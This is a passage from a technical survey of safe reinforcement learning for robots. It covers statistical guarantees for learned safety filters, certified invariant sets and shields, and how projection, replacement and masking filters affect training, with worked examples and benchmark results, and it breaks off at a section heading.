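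If the feasibility policy was trained with an approximate model, such as the one that tests 64 points on each curve, the check has to be more accurate than that model. In the second paper on flows, the program corrected a simulated spaceship's actions using a learned linear model like the one in Dalal and colleagues' safety layer. Violation rates on the two spaceship tasks were still 12.06 and 10.78 per cent after correction.

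Even a perfect check corrects only the errors in which an unsafe action is classified as safe. If a feasible action has no code, the objective policy can never choose it, so it never reaches the check.

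## What can be certified about a learned set

A final check on each action makes a robot safe only if the check is correct, and a check learned from data may be wrong. A certificate is a proved statement about a set or a policy, together with its assumptions and, if it relies on data, its probability of error. Papers on safe learning often call this a guarantee, but they use the word for statements of very different strength.

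### Three meanings of "guarantee"

A worst-case guarantee is the hard guarantee from the first section. The check on the cart, for example, gives one that covers every disturbance up to 0.3. Such a guarantee involves no probability, but it depends entirely on the model.

A confidence guarantee contains two probabilities. Suppose engineers test a filter in randomly drawn runs and conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that it fails in at most 1 per cent of runs. The 1 per cent is a limit on how often the filter fails on the robot, and the 95 per cent accounts for the chance that the test runs were unrepresentative. If many teams repeated the whole procedure with new data, at most one in 20 would reach a false conclusion.

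An average guarantee combines the two probabilities into one. It limits the failure rate to at most 1 per cent on average over all the data sets the engineers might have drawn, so the rate for the data set they actually have may be higher.

Confidence and average guarantees both depend on the mix of situations in the tests. Suppose a drone always crosses open rooms safely and always hits the frame of a narrow door. If one test run in 100 involves a narrow door, its failure rate in the tests is 1 per cent, but it will fail every time for someone who flies it only through narrow doors.

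A certified set protects any agent that stays inside it, whereas a certificate for a policy covers only one network with fixed weights and is no longer valid once training changes them. Certifying a policy is usually much easier, because only the actions it takes have to be safe.

### What failure-free runs prove

If a robot fails in a fraction $p$ of its runs, the probability that it completes $n$ independent runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

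$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ runs without a failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most about $3/n$. A thousand runs give a bound of 0.3 per cent, and a bound of one in a million requires three million runs. With one failure the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and with two to about $6.3/n$. The humanoid filter in *FAITH* had about two violations in 4,096 walking episodes, so its true rate could be up to 0.15 per cent, even in the same simulator with the same policy.

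The risk of 0.1 per cent per step from the first section means a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure in 1,000 independent steps. To keep the risk of a run of that length below 1 per cent, the risk per step must be at most about one in 100,000, and showing this by testing takes about 300,000 independent steps without a failure. A robot that is standing firmly now will probably still be standing a moment later, so successive steps of one run are not independent, and it is safer to count whole runs.

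These formulas do not depend on the number of action dimensions, so a thousand failure-free runs give the same guarantee for a humanoid with 29 joints as for a cart, provided that later runs resemble the tests.

### Why training invalidates a test

Many statistical methods express this resemblance as exchangeability, which means that reordering the test runs and the new run does not change their joint probability. An agent that keeps learning breaks this condition because its new runs come from a different policy than the test runs.

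Suppose a learned filter's only flaw is that it accepts full throttle close to a wall. In 1,000 test runs the agent drives slowly and never proposes full throttle there. No run fails, which gives an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on the failure rate. The agent then learns that driving fast earns more reward, so it proposes full throttle near the wall and crashes in every run. The bound was correct for the old policy but does not apply to the new one. Reward can steer training towards such flaws, since the dangerous actions that a filter wrongly accepts are often fast or direct.

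Engineers can freeze the policy after each change and test it again with new runs. If they want to be 95 per cent confident about 100 versions at once, they can set each test's error probability to 0.05 per cent, which raises the bound from $3/n$ to $7.6/n$.

They can also collect evidence about the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Training does not change this probability, because it depends on the machine and its surroundings, not on the policy. A new policy visits other states, but the old recordings remain valid for the transitions they contain. This makes it possible to certify a set while the agent is still learning.

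### Certifying a set: invariant sets from data

Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, use recorded transitions to build a probabilistic version of the control-invariant set. From each state in this set, some policy must keep the system inside for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. They assume a linear Markov decision process, in which the engineer can supply a list of functions of the state and action, called features, such that every transition probability is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The system itself does not have to be linear.

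The program starts with a candidate set and works backwards from the last step. States inside the candidate score 1 and all others score 0. For the step before, the program fits a linear function of the features to the scores of the recorded next states, which estimates the probability of staying inside after each action. It then subtracts a margin:

$$\ell(s,a) = \theta\cdot\phi(s,a) - \beta\,\sigma(s,a).$$

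Here $\phi$ contains the features, $\theta$ contains the fitted weights, and $\sigma$ is large if few recordings resemble this state and action. The factor $\beta$ depends on the desired confidence. The new score of a state is the value of $\ell$ for its best action, clipped to $[0,1]$. After $N$ rounds, the candidate passes if each of its states still scores at least $1-\varepsilon$.

The same calculation gives a safe action map, which lists every action with $\ell(s,a) \ge 1-\varepsilon$. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, and the estimate for an action is 0.99 with a margin of 0.06. Then $\ell(s,a)$ is 0.93, which is below 0.95, so the action is not on the list. With four times as many similar recordings, the margin shrinks to about 0.03 and $\ell(s,a)$ rises to about 0.96, so the action is listed.

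For more than one step, the agent cannot choose freely from these lists, because an action is listed if some good continuation exists. Suppose the first action fails 5 per cent of the time and otherwise leads to a state with a perfectly safe action. If the agent then picks another listed action that also fails 5 per cent of the time, its probability of staying inside for both steps falls from 95 to about 90 per cent. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore require later actions to follow a rule that matches the calculation. Renewing an $N$-step guarantee at every step does not keep the system safe indefinitely, since the risk accumulates as in the calculation above.

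The confidence bound applies to a candidate set chosen without looking at the test data. A program that searches for a set and tests it on the same data tends to find one that passes by luck. For example, if 100 candidate sets each have a true failure rate of 3 per cent and each gets 100 test runs, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one passes without a failure. Feng and colleagues avoid the same problem by choosing measurements without seeing their values.

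The remedy is to build the set with one dataset and certify it with another. The certification runs must start from fresh resets, follow a fixed policy and not be used for training. Relabeling half of the training data as certification data is not enough, because the learning agent influenced what that half contains. Each later set needs new certification data or a further correction.

In a simulated test, a car had to swing back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out, while staying within a permitted range of positions and speeds. The system has two state variables and three actions: push left, push right or do nothing. With one learning algorithm, only 9 of 30 training runs stayed safe throughout without the filter, and all 30 did with it. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28. With another algorithm, the safety results were the same, but the number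 that reached the goal fell from 23 to 20, probably because the filter blocked some of the fast swings. By the $3/n$ rule, 30 safe runs out of 30 are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10 per cent.

The theorem does not cover this test. The researchers tuned the confidence factor by hand. The simulated car also moves without randomness, so the probability of landing beyond a given point jumps from 0 to 1 as the starting state changes. A finite sum of the smooth cosine features they used cannot reproduce such a jump. The theorem also subtracts a margin to account for dividing the states into a grid. With these features and this grid of 6,000 points, the margin would exceed 1, so no state would pass.

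The method also requires a finite list of actions, because it tries every one to find the best. This is impractical for a humanoid with 29 joints. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest replacing the list with an optimisation program or a changing selection of candidates, but have not tested either.

### Certifying a set: learned shields

For systems with finitely many states, a program can estimate each transition probability separately. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each unknown probability with an interval that contains it with high confidence. The shield then assumes the worst combination of probabilities within those intervals.

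Suppose an action has never caused an accident in $n$ tries. The shield uses a two-sided 95 per cent confidence interval, whose upper end for a single probability is about $3.7/n$ instead of $3/n$. If 1,000 intervals all have to be right at once, each is allowed a 0.005 per cent chance of being wrong, and the upper end rises to about $10.6/n$. If the risk limit for this action is 1 per cent, the shield rejects it after 100 tries, when the upper end is 10 per cent, and accepts it after about 1,060. After 20,000 tries the upper end is 0.05 per cent. The learned safe action set grows as more data narrow the intervals.

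A shield that treated the observed accident frequency as the true risk would accept the action after one accident-free try. Even if the true risk were 2 per cent, ten tries would produce no accident 82 per cent of the time.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues limit the risk of a violation over the entire run rather than at each step. Their shield tracks the remaining risk budget. If the budget is 10 per cent and the next action has up to a 4 per cent chance of causing a violation, the agent has an average of 6.25 per cent left for the runs that continue, because $0.04 + 0.96 \times 0.0625 = 0.1$. The agent may divide this remainder unevenly among the next states. They prove that every policy the shield permits meets the limit if the intervals contain the true probabilities. Under further conditions, the permitted policies can also earn as much reward as any policy that meets the limit for all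 probabilities in the intervals.

The researchers tested the method on two variants each of a media streaming task, a grid world and a simple version of Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples for every combination of state and action. In one Pacman variant, too few samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the limit. With more samples, the agents' rewards approached those of agents whose shield used the true probabilities. Shields that used the observed frequencies often broke the limit with small or moderate samples. The safety measurements are coarse, because each evaluation used 15 episodes and the researchers trained three agents per setting. Even 45 episodes without a violation would be consistent with a true violation rate of about 6 per cent.

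This method uses data from a simulator that can start in any state and run any action, including dangerous ones. On a real machine, the agent has to stay safe while it collects data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) therefore rebuilds the shield every 1,000 episodes from the agent's experience so far. It assumes that the engineer knows which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are.

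At first almost every action looks too risky, so the shield falls back on the actions with the lowest estimated risk. In four of the five test systems, it seldom needed this fallback after one or two updates. The fifth system, an aircraft avoiding another aircraft, took longer because the other aircraft moves at random.

A cautious shield can also prevent itself from improving. If the interval for an action's risk runs from 10 to 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, the shield blocks the action, so the agent never tries it and the interval doesn't narrow. Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield in 5 per cent of its steps and choose at random among all actions. The probability of at least one unchecked action in a 100-step episode is then 99.4 per cent, so these agents have no safety guarantee during training.

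The default version of the method gives no guarantee after training either, because its intervals have no proven probability of containing the truth. A version with proven intervals needed more data and sometimes did not become precise enough. Its guarantee covers a single estimate at 90 per cent confidence. If ten successive shields all have to be right, adding their 10 per cent error probabilities gives an upper bound of 100 per cent on the chance that at least one is wrong, so each would need a stricter confidence level.

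The results also depend on how far ahead the shield looks. One of the test systems has a safe road and a more rewarding road that is dangerous in the long run. With a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, the trained agent took the dangerous road and 40.1 per cent of its episodes were unsafe. With 100 steps or more, no episodes were unsafe. In a task near a gravity well, 99.2 per cent of episodes were unsafe without a shield, 4.5 per cent with a shield that knew the true probabilities and about 4 per cent with the adaptive shield. The adaptive shield was more restrictive, however, and the reward was 8.3 instead of 19.9. The largest of the five systems has 2,000 states.

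### Certifying a set of policies: ActSafe

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) certifies a set of policies instead of a finite list of states and actions. The agent starts with at least one policy that the engineer knows to be safe. A Gaussian process learns the system's dynamics from each episode and gives a range of plausible models. The agent may use a policy only if its expected cost stays within a budget under the worst of these models. At first, the agent picks permitted policies that visit the states where the model is most uncertain, because learning about these states lets it use more policies. After a number of episodes, it switches to collecting reward.

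The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, including during training. Because expected cost is an average, a permitted policy may collide in one episode out of ten if every collision costs 1 and the budget is 0.1. The proof assumes Gaussian noise and a known limit on how irregular the system's motion can be. The bumpy rail showed the effect of choosing such a limit badly.

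The rule for adding policies is very strict. A new policy qualifies if it is so similar to a permitted one that even the worst effect of the difference fits the budget. For example, an episode might have 100 steps with a cost of at most 1 each, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and motion and costs that change by at most 1 per unit of action. Changing every action by 0.00001 would then add about 1 to the worst-case cost used by the rule. Under the formula, doubling the episode length also multiplies the number of episodes needed to find a nearly optimal policy by at least 64.

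This version is hard to implement for continuous systems, according to As and colleagues, so their program checks the worst plausible cost of each policy directly. They tested it with a Gaussian process on a pendulum and on CartPole, which has four state variables and one action dimension. The agent incurred no cost in ten training episodes, while two versions without the cautious cost estimate did. However, its caution led to a lower reward on the final task.

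For tasks with camera images, an ensemble of neural networks replaces the Gaussian process. The agent first collected data for 200,000 steps without having to be safe, and then violated its constraints less than the other methods did. However, the theorem does not apply here, because nothing ensures that the true system lies within the range of the networks' predictions.

### Certifying one policy by sampling

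When engineers fit a safe region to sampled runs, the region may fit them by luck, and this becomes more likely the more numbers the engineers can adjust. Scenario optimisation accounts for this. Suppose a program adjusts $d$ numbers to satisfy a convex constraint in each of $N$ random runs. With confidence $1-\delta$, the probability that a new run violates its constraint is at most $\varepsilon$ if

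$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\,\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \delta.$$

With one adjustable number, the formula is the same as the calculation for failure-free runs, and 1,000 runs give a bound of 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. A flat boundary in the action space of a 29-joint humanoid has 30 adjustable numbers, which raises the bound to about 3.9 per cent. The formula cannot certify a neural network fitted to the same runs, because the network's constraints are not convex and it has many thousands of weights, more than the number of runs in a typical test.

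Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, keep the number of adjustable quantities small by using one network to compress camera images into a short code and a flat boundary to separate safe codes from unsafe ones. They fit a strict boundary and a generous one to 1,000 runs of a trained policy, train the policy further, emphasising the states between the two boundaries, and then compute new bounds. The bounds on the violation rate fell from 11 and 41 per cent to 9 and 18 per cent for a simulated four-legged robot with eight motors, and from 21 and 48 per cent to 10 and 15 per cent for CartPole.

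These rates are too high for a machine that could hurt someone, and the true rates may be higher because the paper computes its bounds with a simplified formula. With one adjustable parameter and no failures, the formula gives a violation rate of exactly zero, which no finite number of runs can prove. The method also assumes that the sampled runs resemble those after deployment, so each further round of training requires a new sample.

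Conformal calibration does not use the policy's internal structure. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, apply it to a simulated robot arm that puts a bowl in a drawer. If someone bumps the camera, the policy receives a slightly different image and the arm may move differently. For each of 200 starting situations, the researchers shifted the camera at random by up to 1 degree and 1 millimetre in each direction, and recorded the largest change in any movement command. They took the second largest of the 200 results as their limit. For a new situation and a new random shift, the change stays within this limit with at least 99 per cent probability.

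This guarantee is an average over repeated calibrations. If the researchers repeated the calibration many times, about 40 per cent of their limits would cover fewer than 99 per cent of new situations, and 9 per cent would cover fewer than 98 per cent, but others would make up for this by covering more. Taking the largest of the 200 results as the limit guarantees, with 95 per cent confidence, that it covers at least 98.5 per cent of new situations, in line with the $3/n$ rule.

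Huang and colleagues also trained the policy to react less to camera shifts. Each output of the policy is a sequence of ten seven-dimensional actions. During training, a zonotope represents all the small changes in the compressed image, and the program penalises the width of the resulting set of actions. In the median of three training runs, the certified limit on how much the actions could change was 0.111, compared with 0.191 after ordinary training. This limit doesn't show that the actions are safe, because the policy would still meet it if the arm hit the cabinet with the camera in its normal position.

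Engineers could use the same procedure to choose the margin for a safety critic. They would compare the critic's scores with the measured harm in a few hundred runs and set the margin to cover nearly all the errors. This coverage would hold on average for the policy that produced those runs, but it would no longer be guaranteed once the policy was trained against the critic.

### Proofs about a learned model

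If one neural network models the system's motion and another is the policy, a program can compute an enclosure of all the states they can reach together. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) train policies for which this computation can verify safety over as many steps as possible. Training begins with a short horizon and extends it gradually, returning to starting states that were unsafe or nearly unsafe. If no single policy works for all starting states, the program keeps the current one for the states it covers and trains another for the rest. In two driving tasks and three drone tasks, they verified safety over horizons up to ten times as long as with earlier methods.

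The result is a worst-case guarantee for every starting state in the region, but it applies to the network that describes the motion, which the proof treats as exact. On a real drone, small errors add up. Suppose the network is wrong by at most 1 millimetre per step, and the drone and its policy enlarge any existing deviation by up to 5 per cent per step. After 50 steps the drone could be

$$\frac{1.05^{50}-1}{0.05} \approx 209 \text{ millimetres}$$

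from its predicted position. A proof that the drone stays 10 centimetres away from an obstacle in the model would not protect the real one. Engineers would have to add a disturbance bound fitted to measured data, and the certificate would then be only as reliable as that bound.

A barrier certificate proves safety with no time limit. It is a function $B$ of the state that is positive in every unsafe state, at most zero in every starting state, and decreasing over time wherever it equals zero. A system that starts with $B \le 0$ can then never reach an unsafe state, because $B$ would have to rise through zero, where it is always decreasing. For example, suppose a temperature error $x$ decays according to $\dot x = -x$, starts between −1 and 1, and must stay below 2. The function $B = x - 1.5$ works, because it equals zero only at $x = 1.5$, where it falls at a rate of 1.5.

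Finding such a function by hand is hard for larger systems. Earlier methods trained a neural network on sampled states, checked it with a separate verification program, and started again if the check failed. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) combines training and verification. During training, zonotopes enclose the network's output over whole regions of states, and the loss measures how far these enclosures violate the three conditions. A loss of zero proves that the conditions hold everywhere.

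The method succeeded in all ten training runs on each of 13 test systems, which had between two and nine state variables. On a system with eight variables, it took 1 second on average, compared with 48 seconds for an earlier program that succeeded in only eight of its ten runs. The difficulty depended more on the equations themselves than on their number. One system with two variables took 19 seconds, while one with nine took about 1 second.

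These systems have known equations and no actions or disturbances. Engineers can apply the method to a trained policy by substituting the policy's output for the action in the equations. The certificate then covers only that policy. It does not show which other actions would have been safe, so an agent that is still learning cannot use it as a safe action set.

### Dimensions with and without a certificate

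| Method | What it certifies | What it needs | Largest system shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashimoto and colleagues | Set of states and its safe actions, over a fixed number of steps | Suitable features, initial safe set, separate test data | 2 state variables, 3 possible actions (outside the theorem's assumptions) |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Shield for whole runs | Finite model of the states, samples of every action | Small grid games |
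| Brorholt and colleagues, version with proven intervals | Transition probabilities behind the shield | Known list of possible transitions | 2,000 states |
| As and colleagues, Gaussian process version | Set of policies | Initial safe policy, limit on irregularity | 4 state variables, 1 action dimension |
| Prashant and Easwaran | One policy | 1,000 representative runs | 8 action dimensions |
| Huang and colleagues | Change in one policy's actions | 200 representative runs | 7 action dimensions, 10 steps at a time |
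| Wu and colleagues | One or more policies, for a fixed number of steps | Exact neural model | Simulated drones |
| Kranzlmüller and colleagues | One system without free actions | Exact equations | 9 state variables |

The methods in this table that certify a set handled at most one action dimension or a short list of actions. Learned safe action sets without a certificate have reached six dimensions for the two-legged walker in Eisele and colleagues' experiments, seven for the robot arm with action mapping, and 29 for the humanoid in *FAITH*. The two methods that certify a policy by sampling handled seven and eight dimensions. They could handle more because they reduce each run to a single number or a pass or fail.

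A certificate for a set has to cover every combination of commands in the set. Engineers who know the system's equations can get somewhat further. For example, Kochdumper and colleagues' filter worked with three action dimensions and ten state variables. Yang and colleagues obtained a probabilistic guarantee for a humanoid with 23 joints, but they filtered only its three walking commands and left the individual joints unchecked.

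For a learned filter on all 29 joints, the practical option today is to certify the filter and the task policy together as one fixed policy. About 3,000 independent runs without a failure would bound the failure rate at 0.1 per cent per run. If the engineers trained a new task policy for the same filter, they would have to repeat the test.

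## Training a policy inside the safe set

A sound filter protects any agent training with it, but it also interferes with learning. A learning algorithm improves a policy by connecting its actions with the rewards that followed. When the filter intervenes, the reward follows from an action the policy did not choose. This problem arises whether engineers computed the safe action set or learned it, and it affects replacement, projection and masking differently.

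### How each method changes the actions

When the cart is at position 0.5, the cautious check verifies actions from −1 to 0.2. If the policy draws its actions from a Gaussian with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.2, about 69 per cent of its proposals are above 0.2 and fail the check.

Action replacement executes

$$a^\varphi = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \varphi(s,a)=1,\\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

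If the replacement $\psi(s)$ is a random draw from the verified set, 69 per cent of the cart's actions are spread evenly between −1 and 0.2. The agent explores a lot, but whenever it proposes an unsafe action, it cannot use what it has learned. If the replacement instead comes from a failsafe controller that returns the cart to the middle, 69 per cent of the cart's actions are exactly −0.5.

Action projection executes the closest verified action:

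$$a^\varphi = \arg\min_{\hat a}\ \|a-\hat a\| \quad \text{such that } \varphi(s,\hat a)=1.$$

Now 69 per cent of the cart's actions are exactly 0.2, so the agent tries the boundary far more often than anything else.

Action masking is simple if the agent chooses from a list. The program sets the probability of every unverified action to zero and scales up the rest. For example, if an unverified action has probability 0.5 and two verified ones have 0.3 and 0.2, the verified ones get 0.6 and 0.4. For continuous actions, the box mask from Krasowski and colleagues leaves this cart only the range from −0.2 to 0.2, as shown earlier, so the program multiplies every action by 0.2. The distribution keeps its shape, with mean 0.06 and standard deviation 0.04, and no probability piles up at the boundary. But the scaling also changes proposals that were already safe, such as 0.1, which becomes 0.02.

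### What the agent records

After each step, the agent stores the state, an action, the reward and the next state, and later learns from these records. With a filter, engineers have to decide which action and which reward to store. Suppose the cart's reward is its position, the agent proposes 0.4 and the filter projects this to 0.2. Without a disturbance, the cart moves to 0.7. Krasowski and colleagues compare four options:

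| Option | Stored action | Stored reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Adaption penalty | 0.4 | 0.7 minus a penalty |
| Safe action | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Both | One record with 0.4, one with 0.2 | Penalty only in the record with 0.4 |

On-policy algorithms such as PPO assume that the stored actions come from the current policy, which favours storing the proposed action. Off-policy algorithms such as SAC can learn from actions of any origin, so they can use the executed action. The choice matters more when the filter substitutes actions that are unlikely under the policy. The projected action of 0.2 is half a standard deviation from the mean of the cart's policy, while a random replacement of −0.9 is six standard deviations away, so the policy would almost never sample it.

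### The Munich benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich tested these choices on a pendulum, which has one action dimension, and on the first section's quadrotor, which has two. They trained five algorithms with ten random seeds each: TD3, SAC, DQN, PPO with continuous actions, and PPO with discrete actions. All filters used the same set of safe states, and no filtered agent violated a constraint.

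On the quadrotor, random replacement gave the highest average reward across the five algorithms when the agents stored the actions they proposed. It also intervened less often than projection. Masking worked well on the pendulum but gave mixed results on the quadrotor.

Penalizing each intervention improved both replacement and projection, and agents trained with a penalty earned more reward than the average unfiltered agent. A constant penalty was enough. Storing the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement, most clearly for PPO. One would expect this difference because the two filters move actions by different distances.

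Projection also leaves the system close to the edge of the safe states. After an action of 0.2, the cart is at about 0.7, where the verified set has length 1. An average random replacement, −0.4, would take it to about 0.1, where the set has length 1.4. A few unsafe proposals in a row can therefore leave a projecting filter with a very small verified set. Small rounding errors can then make the filter's optimisation problem unsolvable, so it needs a failsafe controller as a backup.

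The ranking may be specific to these tasks. Both reward the agent for staying near the middle of the safe region, so a filter that moves it away from the edge also helps it with the task. If the best actions were at the boundary, random replacement would repeatedly interfere with the task. The best way to choose a replacement is also unsettled. Krasowski and colleagues cite a study of energy systems in which a failsafe controller worked better than random draws.

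### Why projection loses gradient

Many algorithms improve a policy using the gradient, which measures how the expected reward would change if each command were slightly larger or smaller. Projection removes part of this gradient.

Suppose an agent has two commands and the only safety rule is that the first must not exceed 0.5. The best action is (0.3, 0.1), but the policy currently proposes (0.9, 0.4). The filter executes (0.5, 0.4), and it would do the same for (0.8, 0.4) or (0.6, 0.4). Lowering the first command a little doesn't change the executed action, so the gradient for that command is zero. The agent can learn to correct the second command, but it keeps proposing 0.9 for the first, so it ends up executing (0.5, 0.1) and does not discover that 0.3 would be better. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

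In this example the executed action depends on the proposal through the matrix

$$\frac{\partial a^\varphi}{\partial a} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

which deletes the first entry of any gradient that passes through it. Each flat boundary that the corrected action touches normally costs one direction. An agent with 29 commands that touches one boundary keeps 28 directions, but if the safe action set is a box and 12 commands exceed their limits, it loses 12. An agent with only one command loses everything.

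### A filter in the policy or in the environment

Engineers can treat a projecting filter as part of the environment or build it into the policy as its last layer. If the filter is part of the environment, the agent learns from the actions it proposes and has to find out by experience how the filter changes them. If it is part of the policy, the critic scores only executed actions, and the training program calculates gradients through the filter.

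Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable expected reward is the same whether the filter is in the environment or in the policy. For some algorithms with random policies, including A2C, even the training updates are identical. For algorithms with deterministic policies, such as TD3, the two versions lose the gradient in different places. With the filter in the environment, a perfect critic would be flat in the direction that the projection removes. A real critic is a neural network with errors, so it can have some slope in that direction, which sometimes leads the policy back to the safe set. With the filter in the policy, the zeros in the matrix are exact, so no gradient remains in that direction.

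The experiments support this analysis. The researchers trained each version seven times on a pendulum, a quadrotor, an energy management task and a navigation task. With TD3, the two versions performed about equally well on the pendulum. The version with the filter in the environment did clearly better on the other three tasks, where several runs of the other version failed to converge.

The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. In the example above, the distance is 0.4, and the penalty restores a nonzero slope for the first command. If the filter is in the environment, engineers subtract the penalty from the reward. If it is in the policy, they can add the penalty to the training loss, but the penalty then covers only the current step and pushes the proposed action no further than the boundary of the safe set. Markgraf and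 colleagues instead train a second critic to predict all future penalties, which can also steer the agent away from states where the filter will soon have to intervene.

The second critic worked better on the pendulum, quadrotor and energy tasks, while the simpler loss worked better on the navigation task, where the best actions are usually near the boundary anyway. On every task, at least one of these improved versions matched or beat TD3 with a reward penalty and the filter in the environment, but placing the filter in the policy took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. Large penalties made the agent much worse on the pendulum when the filter was in the environment. For A2C, every remedy slightly reduced performance on the navigation task.

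### Gradients from a differentiable simulator

Some simulators can compute the exact gradient of the reward with respect to an action, so the agent does not have to estimate it from trial and error. Walter and colleagues combined such simulators with filters, using an algorithm called SHAC. Losing gradient in the filter matters more here, because SHAC relies on the gradients that the simulator passes back through it.

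They compared projection with the ray mask, which pulls every action towards the centre of the safe action set. The ray mask never removes a direction of the gradient completely, but it weakens the gradient along the line to the centre. If the action space and the safe action set are discs with the same centre, and the safe set has a fifth of the radius, a fifth of the gradient in that direction remains.

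The table shows the average return after training with ten seeds (closer to zero is better). It leaves out runs that got stuck.

| Task | Algorithm | No filter | Projection | Ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | SHAC | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| | SAC | −14 | −1,083 | −424 |
| | PPO | −596 | −10 | −12 |
| Quadrotor | SHAC | −157 | −333 | −251 |
| | SAC | −1,046 | −338 | −377 |
| | PPO | −1,710 | −402 | −379 |
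| Energy management | SHAC | −114,164 | −89,167 | −8,793 |
| | SAC | −5,225 | −150,179 | −1,843 |
| | PPO | −2,739 | −2,293 | −339,006 |

Both filters reduced SHAC's return on the quadrotor, projection more than the other. Two of SHAC's ten pendulum runs with projection got stuck, compared with one run without a filter. Adding the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions to the training loss brought projection roughly level with unfiltered training.

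The researchers also designed a version of the ray mask that moves safe actions less. If the action space runs from −1 to 1 and the safe action set from −0.2 to 0.2, the ordinary mask turns 0.1 into 0.02, while the new one turns it into about 0.09. Combined with the extra loss term, the new mask gave the best filtered results on the quadrotor, and all its runs converged.

No filter was best for every algorithm. On the energy task, the ray mask helped SHAC and SAC but severely hurt PPO's performance. Walter and colleagues attribute this harm to the weakened gradient. The filters also slowed training. On the pendulum, it took 4.5 to 5.1 times as long with projection and 7.5 to 9.9 times as long with the ray mask.

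### Masks for continuous actions

Boxes fit the safe actions of coupled actuators poorly, so Stolz and colleagues developed three masks for convex sets. The earlier example of a quadrotor with two coupled thrusts shows how the masks differ. The zonotope with centre (0, 0) and generators (0.9, 0.9) and (0.1, −0.1) covers most of the quadrotor's diagonal strip of safe actions. Suppose the policy outputs (0.8, −0.4), which is far outside the strip.

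The ray mask calculates

$$a^r = c + \frac{\lambda_{\text{safe}}}{\lambda_{\text{all}}}\,(a-c),$$

where $c$ is the centre of the safe action set. The distances $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{all}}$ run from $c$ in the direction of $a$ to the edge of the safe action set and to the edge of the action space. The proposal is 80 per cent of the way to the edge of the action space, so the mask executes the action 80 per cent of the way to the edge of the zonotope, about (0.107, −0.053). Projection onto the strip would give (0.3, 0.1). Different proposals always lead to different actions under the ray mask, so there is no aliasing.

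The generator mask treats the policy's output as multipliers for the generators:

$$a^r = c + G\beta.$$

With $\beta = (0.8, -0.4)$, the drone executes (0.68, 0.76). The first entry of $\beta$ now controls how hard the drone climbs, and the second controls how much it turns. The policy needs one output per generator, and if there are more generators than action dimensions, different outputs can produce the same action.

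The distributional mask keeps the policy's own distribution inside the safe action set and removes the rest:

$$\pi^r(a|s) = \frac{\pi(a|s)}{Z}\ \text{ for safe } a, \qquad Z = \int_{\text{safe}}\pi(a|s)\,da.$$

If the policy is a Gaussian centred on (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 0.3 for each thrust, 36 per cent of its distribution lies in the zonotope, so the mask multiplies the density there by about 2.8. To draw an action, the program takes a random walk inside the set, each time picking a random direction and drawing a new point along the line in that direction. The walk takes $N^3$ steps for $N$ action dimensions, which is 216 for six dimensions and 24,389 for a humanoid with 29.

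Stolz and colleagues trained PPO with each mask in four simulations, using ten seeds. In Seeker, a point must reach a goal behind an obstacle. The two quadrotors must hover, and the two-legged walker has the power limit described earlier. The table gives average returns after training, which can be compared only within a column.

| | Seeker | Planar quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
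| Action dimensions | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Allowed share of action space | 70% | 28% | 25% | 8% |
| No filter | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Random replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | Not tested |

On the quadrotors, replacement did about as well as the masks. On Seeker it did much worse. It often reached the goal during training, but it failed to do so in all ten test runs that the paper illustrates. The researchers attribute this to switching off the policy's randomness after training, which suggests that random actions had been helping the agent get around the obstacle.

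They suspect, based on Seeker and the quadrotors, that masking beats replacement when the safe action set is not too small. The walker does not fit this pattern, since its allowed set was the smallest, yet masking won by a wide margin. Its set is also the same in every state, which may make learning with a mask easier.

The generator mask probably performed worse on the walker because the policy had to output 36 numbers to control six joints. In early tests with 12 generators, it did better than the ray mask, although the smaller set described the power limit less accurately.

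Training the walker took 1.6 times as long with the generator mask as without a filter, 2.5 times with replacement and 2.7 times with the ray mask. With the distributional mask it would have taken about 170 times as long, roughly 60 hours instead of 21 minutes, so the researchers left it out. On Seeker, where an unfiltered run takes under three minutes, the generator and ray masks took 16 and 19 times as long. Computing the safe action set at every step took most of this time.

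### Truncated policies

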